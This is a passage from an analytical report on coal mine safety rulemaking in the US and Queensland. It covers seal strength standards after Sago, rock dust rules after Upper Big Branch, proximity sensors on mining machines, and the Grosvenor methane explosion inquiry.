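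They lacked a good idea of how strong a seal needed to be. Gates and colleagues noted that neither the Bureau of Mines nor NIOSH had run a full-scale explosion in a sealed area before 2006. At MSHA's request, NIOSH then set off two explosions at Lake Lynn with the same amount of methane. In the first, the main tunnel stayed open, and the pressure about 312 feet from the closed end reached 28 psi. In the second, a seal closed the tunnel at 320 feet, and the pressure there reached 50 psi. At a side seal 64 feet further back, the pressure rose from 25 psi in the first test to 38 psi in the second, most likely because the blast had rebounded. Earlier research had concentrated on open tunnels, so it would have tended to understate the load on a seal.

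### Bulletins first, then research, then the rule

MSHA tightened its requirements before this research was finished. On 1 June 2006, less than two weeks after Darby, it issued a bulletin that stopped mines from building new seals with alternative materials. A second bulletin on 19 July let them resume, but required the new seals to withstand 50 psi. These bulletins had more force than a Queensland alert because an MSHA district manager had to approve each mine's seals as part of its ventilation plan, and could refuse a plan that did not meet the new figure.

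Between the two bulletins, Congress passed the Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act (MINER Act). Section 10 ordered the Secretary of Labor to issue standards on sealing by 15 December 2007 and to raise the 20 psi requirement, but left the new number to the engineers.

NIOSH published a draft of its research on 8 February 2007. MSHA completed its Sago report on 9 May and published the emergency standard on 22 May. It justified not seeking public comment beforehand partly by citing gaps in its own July bulletin. The bulletin required only a single check of the air behind existing seals. It did not cover explosions above 50 psi, or cutting and welding near a seal, which had probably set off the Darby explosion.

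### How NIOSH and MSHA chose the new pressures

Zipf and colleagues started from the physics of burning methane instead of from past accidents. Their calculations produced three pressures.

If methane and air burn in a completely closed space, the gas can't expand, so the pressure rises to about 132 psi absolute. Subtracting normal atmospheric pressure, 14.7 psi, leaves about 117 psi, which the researchers rounded to 120.

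In a long enough tunnel, the flame can accelerate past the speed of sound and become a detonation. The shock wave then bounces off the seal, which raises the pressure further. The calculated peak was 653 psi absolute, or about 640 psi above atmospheric pressure, before it fell back to 120 psi. NIOSH thought this was possible where the flame could travel more than 165 feet before reaching the seal.

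The lowest figure, 50 psi, applied if the mine monitored the gas and kept any explosive pocket small, so that the expanding gas could push into the harmless gas around it. The researchers estimated this pressure with computer models, which they checked against test explosions at Lake Lynn.

MSHA kept the three levels but changed when the highest applied and did not set a figure for it:

| Required strength | When NIOSH recommended it | When MSHA required it |
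|---|---|---|
| 50 psi | The mine monitors the area and keeps explosive pockets within 16 feet in length and 40% of the sealed volume | The mine monitors the area and keeps it inert, meaning unable to explode |
| 120 psi | No monitoring, and a flame path of less than 165 feet | No monitoring, and none of the conditions in the row below |
| 640 psi (NIOSH) or an unspecified figure above 120 psi (MSHA) | No monitoring, and a flame path of more than 165 feet | No monitoring, and an explosive mixture throughout the area, likely pressure piling or a likely detonation |

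This departed substantially from the research. A large unmonitored area could need a 640 psi seal under NIOSH's approach but only a 120 psi seal under MSHA's. MSHA argued that it had no data showing that real mines needed more than 120 psi, and that accident reports over 30 years recorded higher pressures only in rare detonations. NIOSH had also said that it needed further studies before it could offer a simplified version of the 640 psi load. The 93 psi figure from Sago was only a minimum, so it could not show whether 120 psi was enough. NIOSH calculated that seals of reasonable thickness made from ordinary building materials could withstand 640 psi, so the higher standard was apparently possible to meet.

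Zipf, Brune and Thimons (2009) later explained in *Progress Toward Improved Engineering of Seals and Sealed Areas of Coal Mines* that the research gave the worst pressures that could develop, whereas MSHA's rule also considered how likely the conditions needed to produce them were.

MSHA let mines keep their existing seals if they monitored the gas behind them and kept it inert, or raised the seals' strength to at least 120 psi. There were more than 14,000 of these seals, and the air and roof around an old seal can be dangerous to work in. For most of them, the immediate change was to gas monitoring rather than to the wall itself.

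### What operators objected to

The National Mining Association (2007), the main lobby for American mining companies, denied that there was an emergency. It argued that thousands of seals had stood for decades without posing any danger, "and certainly not a grave one". It also complained that the agency's seven bulletins and two sets of questions and answers had confused everyone. MSHA districts made different decisions, and some mines had to suspend work repeatedly. Cumberland Resources (2007), a coal company, pointed out that operators had to comply before they could comment, which is how Congress had designed the emergency power to work.

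The association also attacked the NIOSH research, submitting three technical reviews. In one, Martin Hertzberg argued that methane and air would not mix evenly in a sealed area and that a detonation there was "virtually impossible". NIOSH added a section to its final report in July 2007 arguing that the gases would mix fairly evenly within days. Chevron Mining (2007) warned that rules for "speculative or remote hazards" might make mines less safe overall.

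Despite these criticisms, the association's own proposed wording kept MSHA's three strength levels of 50 psi, 120 psi and above 120 psi. Its practical objections were mostly about monitoring, the range of gas levels that counted as safe and the kinds of seal that mines could use. It may have focused its criticism on NIOSH's 640 psi figure to stop MSHA from adopting it.

MSHA's *Sealing of Abandoned Areas* (2008), the permanent rule, answered the main objections:

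| Objection | MSHA's reply |
|---|---|
| Each mine should set its seal strength through its own risk analysis | Nobody had supplied evidence on the cost, feasibility or safety of doing this |
| Mines should have up to 24 hours to take a further sample after a dangerous gas reading | Mines must take a second sample immediately and notify MSHA whatever it shows |
| Solid concrete block seals had held more than 95 psi in a NIOSH test | The test applied a steady load in a small chamber and did not reproduce an explosion |
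| Removing old cables before sealing is sometimes impractical or unsafe | Mines may leave a cable if removal is unsafe, but must then build a seal of at least 120 psi |
| Seals cost $12,000 to $25,000 each, and MSHA had understated this | MSHA's own estimates ran from about $7,370 to $38,550, depending on the type |

The reply on block seals depends on the fact that a force applied all at once strains a wall about twice as much as the same force applied gradually. The permanent rule was therefore based on pressure that arrives instantly and lasts at least four seconds. An engineer designing for a steady load had to double the figure, so a "50 psi" seal needed to hold 100 psi and a "120 psi" seal needed to hold 240 psi. A block seal that had held 95 psi fell just short of the 100 psi needed for the lowest class.

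MSHA's answer on cost is less complete. The agency showed that the company's prices were within the agency's range, but the total cost depended on how many seals of each type mines would build.

MSHA changed some details in response to comments. Mines in the western states wanted to keep using seals between neighbouring blocks of coal, partly to control spontaneous combustion. MSHA allowed these seals to meet a less demanding test, in which pressure rises more slowly, because loose rock nearby gives a flame less room to accelerate. It also let mines account for carbon dioxide when deciding whether a sealed area could explode.

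The permanent rule took effect on 18 April 2008, about eight weeks after the nine-month deadline. The delay may have been partly due to a computer study of Sago by the US Army Corps of Engineers. MSHA received a draft in May 2007 but did not publish it until December, when it reopened the comment period and arranged another hearing. MSHA gave the study little weight because much of the data behind it was speculative. Occupational Health & Safety had reported that the emergency standard beat the MINER Act's deadline by seven months, but the permanent rule missed it by four.

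The complaint that districts are inconsistent has lasted much longer than the dispute over the numbers. *NMA Submits Comments on MSHA Deregulatory Proposals* (Krivokuca, 2025) reports that the association supported three proposals to reduce district managers' discretion, including over ventilation plans. District managers had used those plans in 2006 to enforce the 50 psi standard before any new rule existed.

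### Shelters: research before the rule

The barricade at Sago had not kept out carbon monoxide, so Congress also considered underground shelters, but it chose a slower process than it had for seals. The MINER Act required NIOSH to study shelters first, including through field tests, and to report within 18 months. NIOSH reported in December 2007. MSHA proposed a rule in June 2008 and issued it on 31 December, almost three years after the accident. The rule required coal mines to provide shelters or other refuges with enough breathable air for 96 hours.

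There was a good case for waiting, because a shelter that overheats or leaks could kill people who might otherwise have walked out, and manufacturers had little experience building them for coal mines. But the delay left miners without a federal requirement for shelters.

The United Mine Workers of America challenged this rule in court, arguing that MSHA should have required some of the practical training every three months instead of once a year. In October 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the agency to justify its choice or reopen the question.

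### Upper Big Branch and rock dust

The explosion at Upper Big Branch on 5 April 2010 was the deadliest in an American coal mine for 40 years. MSHA's investigators concluded that a fairly small methane ignition had grown into a coal dust explosion that spread through miles of tunnels.

Coal dust on a mine floor becomes explosive only when something, such as a methane explosion, lifts it into the air. The burning dust then pushes more air ahead of it, which raises more dust and feeds the flame. Gates and colleagues cited research showing that 13 cubic feet of methane, mixed with enough air to explode, could start this process.

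Mines therefore spread rock dust, usually crushed limestone, over their tunnels. The blast lifts the rock dust along with the coal dust, and the rock dust absorbs heat without burning. With enough of it in the cloud, the flame cannot heat the next coal particles enough to ignite them. Something similar may have happened by accident at Sago, where investigators thought powder from the shattered seals had helped stop the flame.

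Since 1969, federal law had required the dust in a mine's tunnels to be at least 80% incombustible where they carry used air out and at least 65% where they bring fresh air in. The 65% limit was based on coal particle sizes from the 1920s. Modern machines produce finer dust, which has more surface for its weight and so heats up and burns faster. More rock dust is needed to stop it from burning.

Well before the Upper Big Branch explosion, NIOSH had begun studying how much limestone dust was needed to prevent coal dust explosions. Together with MSHA, it collected dust from mines across the country and found that the coal particles in fresh-air tunnels were finer than in the 1920s. It also tested mixtures of coal and limestone dust in explosions at Lake Lynn. *Explosion Prevention in United States Coal Mines* (Brune, Cashdollar and Zipf) also describes a handheld meter that uses reflected light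 to determine whether such a mixture could explode. NIOSH published its main findings in May 2010, a month after the disaster, and recommended 80% incombustible content in all tunnels.

Raising the required incombustible content from 65% to 80% slightly more than doubles the incombustible material a mine needs for each kilogram of coal dust, from about 1.9 kilograms to 4.

MSHA adopted the 80% requirement in an emergency standard on 23 September 2010. Newly mined areas had to comply by 7 October and all others by 22 November. The permanent rule followed on 21 June 2011, two days before the nine-month deadline, and kept the 80% requirement.

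| | Seals | Shelters | Rock dust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 2 January 2006 | 2 January 2006 | 5 April 2010 |
| Main NIOSH findings | February 2007 (draft) | December 2007 | May 2010 |
| Emergency standard | 22 May 2007 | None | 23 September 2010 |
| Permanent rule | 18 April 2008 | 31 December 2008 | 21 June 2011 |
| Accident to first new rule | 16 months | 36 months | 5½ months |

Three cases are too few to prove that finished research speeds up rulemaking. The rock dust change was also simpler, since mines already had the material and the equipment to spread it, and the emergency standard only extended an existing figure to more tunnels. Still, MSHA could cite a specific number from completed tests within weeks of Upper Big Branch, while after Sago, NIOSH first had to work out what a seal should withstand.

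### The bill that Congress did not pass

The 80% requirement alone probably would not have saved the miners at Upper Big Branch. MSHA's investigators reported in December 2011 that the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had not applied enough rock dust to meet even the old requirement. They also found that the company had kept hazards out of the official record books and that staff had warned people underground when inspectors arrived. At Sago, by contrast, even properly built seals would have failed.

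Stronger enforcement depended more on Congress than on another technical standard. The Robert C. Byrd Mine Safety and Health Act would have given MSHA power to demand documents and testimony in its investigations, increased criminal penalties, protected miners who reported hazards and made it easier to act against mines with repeated violations. Business groups opposed it as too broad and too punitive. On 8 December 2010 the House of Representatives voted 214 to 193 in favour, but the bill failed because House leaders had brought it up under a fast procedure that required a two-thirds majority.

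MSHA tightened its rules on repeat violators through ordinary rulemaking in January 2013. It could not use rulemaking to give itself the subpoena powers or raise the criminal penalties.

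## Deaths by continuous mining machines: a sensor rule after three decades

Continuous mining machines crushed, pinned or struck 35 American coal miners to death between 1984 and early 2014, according to *MSHA's Main*, a January 2015 press release from the Department of Labor. This was more than the number killed at Upper Big Branch, but the miners died at a rate of about one a year, and none of the deaths led Congress to order a rule. In 1998, MSHA suggested that it might have to require a sensor that stops the machine. It had approved two such devices by 2006. It later planned an emergency standard but dropped the plan in 2011, then issued a binding rule in January 2015. Mines had until March 2018 to fit the sensors to their last machines.

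### The machine and the sensor

A continuous mining machine cuts coal with a rotating steel drum covered in tungsten carbide teeth. The coal travels along a conveyor, whose rear boom swings from side to side to load shuttle cars. In 2011, operators ran about 97% of these machines by remote control, usually standing or walking close by without the protection of a cab.

The main danger comes when the machine moves to a new place to cut, which miners call tramming, or repositions within the same place. The tunnel is narrow, visibility is poor and the floor may be slippery. If the machine turns or its boom swings towards someone, it can pin them against the tunnel wall. In its final rule, *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines* (2015), MSHA counted 34 deaths from 1984 to 2013 that a sensor could have prevented. All 34 happened while the machine was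 tramming or repositioning.

A proximity detection system measures how close a miner is to a machine and stops the machine before it reaches them. In the most common design, antennas on the machine create a magnetic field that weakens with distance. Each miner wears a small device that measures the field's strength and reports it to a processor wired into the machine's controls. The processor sets off a warning when the miner enters an outer zone and stops the machine from moving when the miner enters an inner zone. One manufacturer, Matrix, reversed the arrangement, so the miner's device creates the field and sensors on the machine detect it.

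This is close to what Barnes, the Queensland coroner, called a hard barrier, but the approved systems cannot detect a miner who is not wearing the device.

### From the first study to a planned emergency standard

According to MSHA's 2011 proposed rule, *Proximity Detection Systems for Continuous Mining Machines in Underground Coal Mines*, a 1998 MSHA study of accidents with remote-controlled machines concluded that if changes to working practices or machine design did not keep miners out of danger, the agency should consider requiring sensors with automatic shutdown. No approved system was on sale for underground mines at the time.

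After a series of deaths, MSHA began working with the industry in 2002 to develop a proximity detection system for continuous mining machines. It looked at three candidates and chose the Nautilus "Buddy System" because engineers could adapt it to these machines fastest. Testing began in 2003, and after several revisions the system met the agreed performance criteria in March 2006. A rival product had passed a field test four months earlier. MSHA approved both in 2006 and a third in 2009, but it certified only that the electronics would not ignite gas, not how well the systems protected miners. Operators later used this to argue against the rule.

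Meanwhile, MSHA tried persuasion through a campaign of alerts, videos, webcasts and talks by inspectors that began in 2004. Continuous mining machines killed nobody from 2005 to 2007. At the long-run average of 1.1 deaths a year, three years without a death would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so the campaign may well have helped. But the deaths resumed, including two in 2010 and another in 2011.

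MSHA asked the public for information about the sensors in February 2010, and its staff went to South Africa that April to see them in use. It then scheduled an emergency temporary standard, which can address existing hazards as well as new ones. In August 2011 it proposed an ordinary rule instead. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Rule on Proximity Detection Systems* (2011), MSHA said it wanted the public to take part before the rule took effect, in line with President Obama's executive order on improving regulation.

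The proposal seems to contain a remnant of the earlier plan. In one place it gives 28 February 2013 as the deadline for fitting sensors to existing machines, 18 months after the proposal appeared. That date makes sense only for a rule that takes effect on publication. The eventual deadline was five years after that date.

Safety advocates objected at once. In *White House Order on Regulations Imperils Mine Workers* (2011), Justin Feldman of the consumer group Public Citizen called MSHA's reasoning flawed and predicted that "this safety rule will take years to develop", with many more deaths and injuries in the meantime. The final rule came almost three and a half years later. MSHA's counts suggest that four more miners died before then in accidents that a sensor could have prevented. An emergency standard would probably not have saved all four, because mines would still have needed time to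 fit the devices.

Public participation accounts for little of the delay. The comment period closed on 28 November 2011, less than three months after the proposal, and MSHA then took more than three years to finish the rule. If MSHA had issued an emergency standard, the Mine Act would have given it nine months to finish the rule.

### What operators objected to, and what MSHA changed

The comments exposed faults in the proposal. MSHA wanted the machine to stop at least 3 feet from a miner. Operators replied that magnetic sensing was too imprecise to guarantee a fixed distance, since slopes, wet floors and machine speed affect where a machine stops. NIOSH agreed that the rule should specify a result rather than a distance. NIOSH was developing a system that could locate each worker and block only the dangerous movements, and a fixed distance could have discouraged such designs.

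The rules for cutting were a bigger problem. MSHA had proposed that the machine should stop before touching its operator even while it was cutting. Commenters warned that this would push operators away from the machine and into the path of shuttle cars. NIOSH added that none of the approved systems could tell whether a machine was cutting coal or just spinning its drum. An internal MSHA study from 2002 had already concluded that the sensor should be on during tramming and off during cutting. The best argument for the slower rulemaking process is that an emergency standard with the same wording would have bound mines before anyone outside the agency could point out the mistake.

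| Subject | Proposal, August 2011 | Final rule, January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | No closer than 3 feet from a miner | Before the machine touches a miner |
| Warning | A sound or a light at 5 feet | A sound and a light on the miner's device, and a light on the machine, with no set distance |
| While cutting | Must stop before touching the operator, and 3 feet from anyone else | No warning or stop required |
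| Deadline for new machines | 3 months | 8 months |
| Deadline for machines in use | 18 months | 36 months, or 18 if already fitted with a sensor |

The longer deadlines addressed the most common complaint about timing. Operators wanted to fit the sensors during scheduled rebuilds, when the machines would be on the surface anyway, and most who proposed a specific deadline asked for 36 months.

MSHA conceded less on other points. Several commenters wanted to keep using a machine with a faulty sensor for up to 24 hours or until the next maintenance shift, with other precautions in place. MSHA allowed the machine to be moved only to get it out of an unsafe spot for repair. One commenter wanted to limit the wearable devices to people who worked closely with the machine every day, but MSHA required them for every miner on the working section, about seven people on average.

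MSHA also rejected the argument that the sensors were not ready. One commenter said that no system had yet proved reliable enough to serve as a safety device in an underground coal mine, but a South African mining company had reported 18 months without a reliability problem. When MSHA proposed the rule, at least 35 of the estimated 1,150 American machines that would need sensors had them. The delay gave MSHA much better evidence. By January 2015, 425 of 863 machines had sensors, and MSHA reported no trouble with electrical interference on any of the 425.

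### Why many operators supported the rule

Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, wrote in *MSHA Publishes Final Rule on Proximity Detection Systems* (2015) that probably no rule the agency had issued in five years had received as much support from labour and industry. As head of the agency, he was not a neutral judge of that support. He also credited the industry with developing the technology. Alliance Resource Partners, a coal company, had fitted sensors to 82 machines, and its chief executive said the company believed they saved lives. Alpha Natural Resources, Affinity Coal and CONSOL Energy used them too.

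A company that has already paid for a safeguard has less to lose from a mandate, and may gain if its competitors have to pay too. MSHA also made the change cheap for these companies, and expected most existing systems to need only small modifications, such as different warning signals.

"Voluntary" may overstate how freely companies acted. From August 2011 they knew that a federal rule was probably coming. West Virginia's own rule took effect in July 2014 and gave mines 34 months to fit sensors to this type of machine, a deadline ten months before the federal one. Virginia let mines choose between a sensor and a designated spotter who watches while the machine moves. MSHA expected mines there to choose the spotter because it cost almost nothing.

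Most of the 425 machines equipped voluntarily worked with only one wearable device, the operator's, so they could not detect other miners. The rule therefore extended protection to the rest of the crew around those machines, as well as to miners working near the other 438.

### How MSHA counted costs and benefits

MSHA needed to compare the price of the sensors with the deaths and injuries they would prevent. For deaths, it used the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate mainly from the extra pay workers receive for riskier jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $870 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they together receive $8.7 million for one expected death, which is the value MSHA used in 2011.

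In its proposal, MSHA counted 30 deaths and 220 injuries from 1984 to 2010 that sensors could have prevented, or about 1.1 deaths and 8 injuries a year. It valued the average injury at about $124,000. The roughly 2% of injuries that cause permanent disability raised that average considerably, because MSHA valued each of them at 40% of a death. MSHA estimated that once every machine had a sensor, the benefits would be $10.7 million a year, against costs of $8.2 million.

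For the final rule, MSHA used the most recent 15 years of accident data and projected that the sensors would prevent 9 deaths and 49 injuries over ten years. It raised its main estimate of the value of a life to $9.2 million and adjusted both costs and benefits for the effects West Virginia's rule would have anyway.

| Final rule, yearly average over ten years | Future benefits discounted at 3% | Future benefits discounted at 7% |
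|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $6.5 million | $6.0 million |
| Costs | $4.7 million | $4.7 million |
| Net benefit | $1.8 million | $1.3 million |

The margin is fairly narrow. If we ignore injuries and discounting, the ten-year cost of $46.7 million equals the value MSHA placed on about five lives. A sensor that cost 50% more would have failed the test on these figures.

MSHA may have undercounted the benefits. It left out the production that mines lose after an accident, which can stop work for a shift or more. It also acknowledged in 2011 that some coal miners have only one local employer, so their wages may not fully reflect the risks they take. In that case, estimates based on pay would undervalue their lives.

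The Mine Act does not require a rule's benefits to exceed its costs, but presidential orders directed agencies to calculate both and to prefer the option with the largest net benefit. Under a separate test, MSHA considered a rule affordable for the industry if it cost less than 1% of revenue. The sensors would cost underground coal mines about 0.02% of their revenue, though closer to 0.5% for mines with fewer than 20 employees.

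### The haulage rule that never arrived

Some commenters in 2011 had asked MSHA to cover other vehicles too. It left them to a separate proposal, which it published in September 2015. This one covered the shuttle cars and ram cars that carry coal away from the cutting machine, as well as scoops, which are low-built loaders. Its death toll was the higher of the two, according to a fact sheet from MSHA (2015), but far fewer of the machines had sensors, as Mining Technology reported:

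| | Continuous mining machines | Haulage machines and scoops |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable deaths | 34 (1984–2013) | 42 (1984–2014) |
| Preventable injuries | 238 | 179 |
| Machines with sensors | 425 of 863 (January 2015) | About 155 of 2,116 (June 2015) |
| Proposed rule | 31 August 2011 | 2 September 2015 |
| Final rule | 15 January 2015 | None |

Haulage machines are harder to fit with sensors. They move faster and come near people much more often, and several may work in the same small area. Many carry drivers, who might be hurt by a sudden stop. MSHA's *Proximity Detection Systems for Mobile Machines in Underground Mines* (2017), a notice reopening the comment period, described a test in which covering the whole rear of a coal hauler also made it stop wherever the operator of the continuous mining machine had to stand. It also reported that a mechanic looking for a hydraulic leak had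 to take off the wearable device so that the machine would start. One manufacturer found that coal production fell by 5% to 10% with the sensors on, although two mine operators told MSHA that their output had later recovered.

MSHA's staff had visited six mines that used 79 of these machines and generally found that the sensors worked. They knew of no driver hurt by an automatic stop. But NIOSH told MSHA that existing systems could not yet provide the protection the industry needed while leaving operators free to work efficiently.

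The industry asked for more time, with some support from the miners' union. Mining companies and the United Mine Workers of America had together asked NIOSH to set up a research partnership on the technical problems, due to finish its work in September 2018. In April 2017 the National Mining Association and several coal companies asked MSHA to keep the record open until then. *Comments of the National Mining Association, Murray Energy Corporation* (Green, 2017) cited interference from the dust monitors that miners wear, and warned that companies that had bought sensors early could lose their investment if MSHA wrote detailed requirements their systems did not meet. It also reported that a senior MSHA official had told a workshop in March that the agency was not working on a final rule and that the research would guide any decision.

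By then the Trump administration had taken office. MSHA moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions, and by the autumn of 2018, when the research was due to end, had removed it from its published agenda, according to JD Supra's *What's on MSHA's Agenda* (2018). As of February 2026, the latest notice on the agency's docket page, *Public comments on Proximity Detection Systems for Mobile Machines in Underground Mines*, was the February 2017 extension of the comment period to 10 April. MSHA has recently focused on removing or loosening requirements, and issued 19 deregulatory proposals in the summer of 2025 (Krivokuca, *MSHA Comment Period Extension for Select Proposed Rules*, 2025). American coal mines therefore have to fit sensors to most of the machines that cut coal, but no federal rule requires them on the vehicles that carry it away.

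## Grosvenor 2020: near misses before the explosion and new duties after it

The Grosvenor coal mine in central Queensland reported 27 dangerous build-ups of methane to the regulator in the ten months before an explosion burned five workers on 6 May 2020. The government set up a public inquiry 16 days later, but the main legal change it led to took effect only in June 2025.

### Two blasts, 15 seconds apart

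Grosvenor was a longwall coal mine run by Anglo American. In a longwall, a cutting machine runs back and forth along a wall of coal beneath a row of hydraulic roof supports. As the supports move forward, the roof behind them collapses and leaves a rubble-filled space called the goaf. Methane seeps into the goaf from coal seams above and below. Mines drain some of this gas before they start cutting, draw more out of the goaf through wells, and dilute the rest with fresh air.

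At about 2:57 p.m. a pressure wave hit the workers at the coal face, 390 metres underground. About 15 seconds later, a second wave brought a flame that seriously burned the five people nearest one end of the face. The Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry's *Report Part II* (2021) concluded that the first wave was probably a methane explosion in the goaf, set off by coal that had heated up on its own. The second probably started with polyurethane resin, about 5,600 litres of which workers had pumped into the roof and coal face three days earlier to hold broken rock together. This resin can reach 146.5°C as it hardens. Once coal from this seam reaches about 100°C, it can keep heating itself until it ignites methane.

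The Board reached these conclusions partly by ruling out other explanations, including lightning, electrical faults and a sudden collapse of the roof, which one expert had favoured for the first wave. It was more confident that the mine had kept the accident from being worse by spreading enough stone dust near the face to prevent a coal dust explosion like the one at Upper Big Branch.

### Forty reports from four mines

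Queensland mines must report methane concentrations of 2.5% or more, half the lowest concentration that can explode, as high potential incidents. The Queensland Coal Mining Board of Inquiry examined 40 of these incidents that occurred from 1 July 2019 to 5 May 2020. Its *Report Part I* (2020) covers 13 of them. The Board left the other 27, all at Grosvenor, for the second part because many witnesses had claimed their right not to incriminate themselves and the Board could not compel them to answer.

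| Mine | Events | Main cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oaky North (Glencore) | 1 | The machine cut into a side opening and disturbed the airflow | Filled these openings before mining through them |
| Moranbah North (Anglo American) | 1 | The floor broke and released gas from a seam just below | Drilled more drainage holes |
| Grasstree (Anglo American) | 11 | Eight involved gas at the same sensor | Agreed a fixed order for moving the roof supports, but took too long to get it across to workers |
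| Grosvenor (Anglo American) | 27 | Mostly more gas than the drainage system could handle | Planned more drainage, but did not limit production |

The Oaky North mine responded well to a near miss. It changed the physical layout instead of just telling workers to be careful, even though it had previously cut through two similar openings without trouble.

Grosvenor already had methane problems two longwall sections before the one where the explosion happened. By May 2018, that earlier section had accounted for 32 methane reports in about five months, 60% of Queensland's total. Managers told inspectors that they would apply the lessons to the next section, but 13 of the 27 events the Board examined happened there.

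The Board called the mine's investigations robust and frank, apart from three that reused the same wording without giving evidence. The investigations repeatedly found that Grosvenor was cutting coal faster than its drainage system could remove the gas. But the proposed solution was to plan more drainage so that the mine could meet its production targets, and nobody proposed cutting less coal in the meantime.

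Mining of the next section began on 9 March 2020 under worse conditions. Advisers had expected one seam above the coal being mined to supply 43% of the gas, but the mine's attempts to drain that seam had failed and managers had dropped the plan. The first methane report came nine days after mining began, and there were 13 more by 21 April. Extra drainage equipment was due in June.

The Board estimated that the mine could safely cut about 10,000 tonnes a day. The mine cut about 20,000 tonnes a day on the eight days with methane reports, compared with about 15,000 a day over the whole period. This suggests a link between higher production and methane reports, though eight days is a small sample. The Board pointed out that the mine cut much more than 10,000 tonnes on seven of those eight days, but this is weaker evidence because an average day was also well over that limit.

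Anglo American rejected the conclusion that it should have cut production. It said it had averaged about 92,000 tonnes a week, below its budget of 100,000. The Board replied that this average included a week when the mine produced no coal, and that keeping the weekly average low does not protect anyone on a day when the gas exceeds the system's capacity. The company's case was also hard to reconcile with evidence from Tyler Mitchelson, the head of its Australian coal business, who had agreed that he would expect senior managers to propose lower production as a short-term fix.

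Managers knew the gas was a problem. Emails from the first three days of May described it as "almost to the point of bordering on being unmanageable". Someone asked whether to slow down, but nobody followed up. The mine's most senior officer wanted to "keep cutting" to get through a stretch of unstable rock.

### What inspectors did with the reports

The inspectorate had paid attention to Grosvenor before the explosion. In July 2019 an inspector suggested a slower cutting method. Inspectors also obtained minutes of the mine's gas meetings and held further discussions in August and October. In October, the mine warned them to expect gas problems in the next section because of drainage difficulties.

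When those problems arose, inspectors paid less attention than they had in 2018. One visited on 19 March 2020 for a general inspection and discussed the first two events, but did not assess the drainage system. On 15 April the mine submitted its investigation reports on several of the March events. These mentioned, in rather cryptic language, that it had not completed the planned drainage. Stephen Smith, the regional inspector, told the inquiry that he had not reviewed whether the analysis in the reports was adequate, and was not aware that anyone else had. He agreed that the inspectorate should carry out such reviews.

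Each event had an ordinary immediate cause, such as a blocked well or a damaged ventilation barrier, so an inspector who read only one report might reasonably have seen no need to step in. The shared cause was easier to see when the reports were read together. The inspectorate had made a similar mistake with Grasstree, where it divided a cluster of related reports among several inspectors.

Grosvenor had kept the inspectors poorly informed. Three days before mining began, it sent them documents that still described the abandoned drainage plan. It had also failed to report some methane events. The Board took this into account but concluded that the mine's history called for close attention, and that inspectors had missed an opportunity to discover that it was producing too much coal for its drainage system.

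It is less clear whether acting on the reports would have prevented the explosion. Methane near the face was below 1% just before the accident, and the reports contained little about coal heating in the goaf. Some of the obvious remedies could have made that heating worse. Stronger drainage draws oxygen into the goaf, which helps coal heat up, and moving the longwall forward more slowly also promotes heating. The mine had recognised the risk from drainage but had scheduled the assessment of it for 31 May, more than 11 weeks after mining started. A thorough review of the methane reports would probably have revealed that this risk had not yet been assessed, which seems the best reason to think a review could have helped.

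### The Brady review

The government already had advice on using reports like these. Sean Brady, an engineer, had reviewed all 47 deaths in Queensland's mines and quarries from January 2000 to July 2019. *Inquiry into coal mining industry safety* (2023), by the state parliament's Transport and Resources Committee, sets out his main findings and many of his recommendations.

Brady argued that most deaths came from a combination of "banal, everyday, straightforward factors", such as a missing or unenforced safeguard, a worker's lack of training, or an absent or inexperienced supervisor. Any one of these might cause no harm for years. He found that human error alone would not have caused the deaths, and warned companies against blaming them on bad luck or freak accidents. O'Connell, the coroner in the third tyre inquest, had objected to the same kind of explanation.

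Brady also thought the industry "drifts into failure". People become more careful after a tragedy, then gradually relax until the next one. He recommended that mines behave more like "high reliability organisations", researchers' term for organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. These organisations look for small failures and encourage staff to report bad news.

His advice on near misses followed from this:

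- The regulator should make reporting much simpler, then analyse the reports and send the lessons back to mines.
- The industry should stop using lost-time injuries, meaning injuries that keep someone off work, as its main measure of safety.
- The regulator should treat the rate of high potential incidents as a measure of how willing mines are to report.

The second point matters because minor injuries and disasters often have different causes. For example, a mine can become very good at preventing sprained ankles while gas builds up in the goaf.

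Brady's review covered only fatal accidents, so it cannot show how often mines had the same failings and nobody died. If poor supervision is common everywhere, we learn little about how much it raises the risk by finding it behind many deaths. The cycle of vigilance is also hard to confirm from so few deaths. At an average of 2.4 a year, chance alone would produce no deaths in about one year in eleven and five or more in about one year in ten. Brady's practical advice depends little on the cycle, though, and Grosvenor supports that advice fairly well.

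A count of incidents is also ambiguous. Grosvenor's 27 reports could have meant that its operator was unusually honest or that the mine was unusually gassy, and someone had to read the reports to find out which.

### How the industry answered

The Board made 65 recommendations in its two reports. It addressed 30 to the coal industry, 30 to RSHQ, three to the industry's advisory committee and two to the mining union. For example, it recommended that mines investigate repeated incidents more rigorously than single ones, and that they adjust production to what their drainage can handle.

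More than a year after the final report, Peter Newman, the chief inspector of coal mines, saw little sign of action. In July 2022 he wrote to every underground coal mine to ask for its plans. By 24 October he had received no replies. Parliament had by then started its own inquiry, and Newman told the committee at a public briefing that the mines had not replied. All of them had answered by 21 November.

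In their replies, every mine concerned accepted 26 of the 30 recommendations. But the committee noted that the figures showed whether mines agreed with a recommendation, not whether they had carried it out. The main disagreement was over whether the safety representatives whom workers elect at each mine should do that job full-time. The Board had asked mines to consider this, and only 6 of 13 agreed. Peabody, a coal company, argued that representatives understand the risks better if they keep doing ordinary work.

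Companies told the committee that safety came before production, but several workers disagreed. Scott Leggett, who inspects open-cut mines for hazards, presented one mine's weekly bonus sheet. Workers had lost $50 in a week when a damaged cable counted as a high potential incident. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, warned that once a bonus depends on an indicator, people will "manage the indicator, not the risk". A bonus scheme like this would undermine Brady's idea of using incident reports to measure openness.

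Tougher enforcement may discourage openness too. Idemitsu Australia, another coal company, said that harsher penalties had made people afraid to share their mistakes. At the industry's safety conference in August 2022, the company heard case studies from New South Wales but few from Queensland. Phil Nobes, who ran a Queensland mine, complained that inspectors now classified every event he asked about as a high potential incident, so mines had stopped calling them for advice. Both had an interest in lighter regulation, but the side effects they described are plausible.

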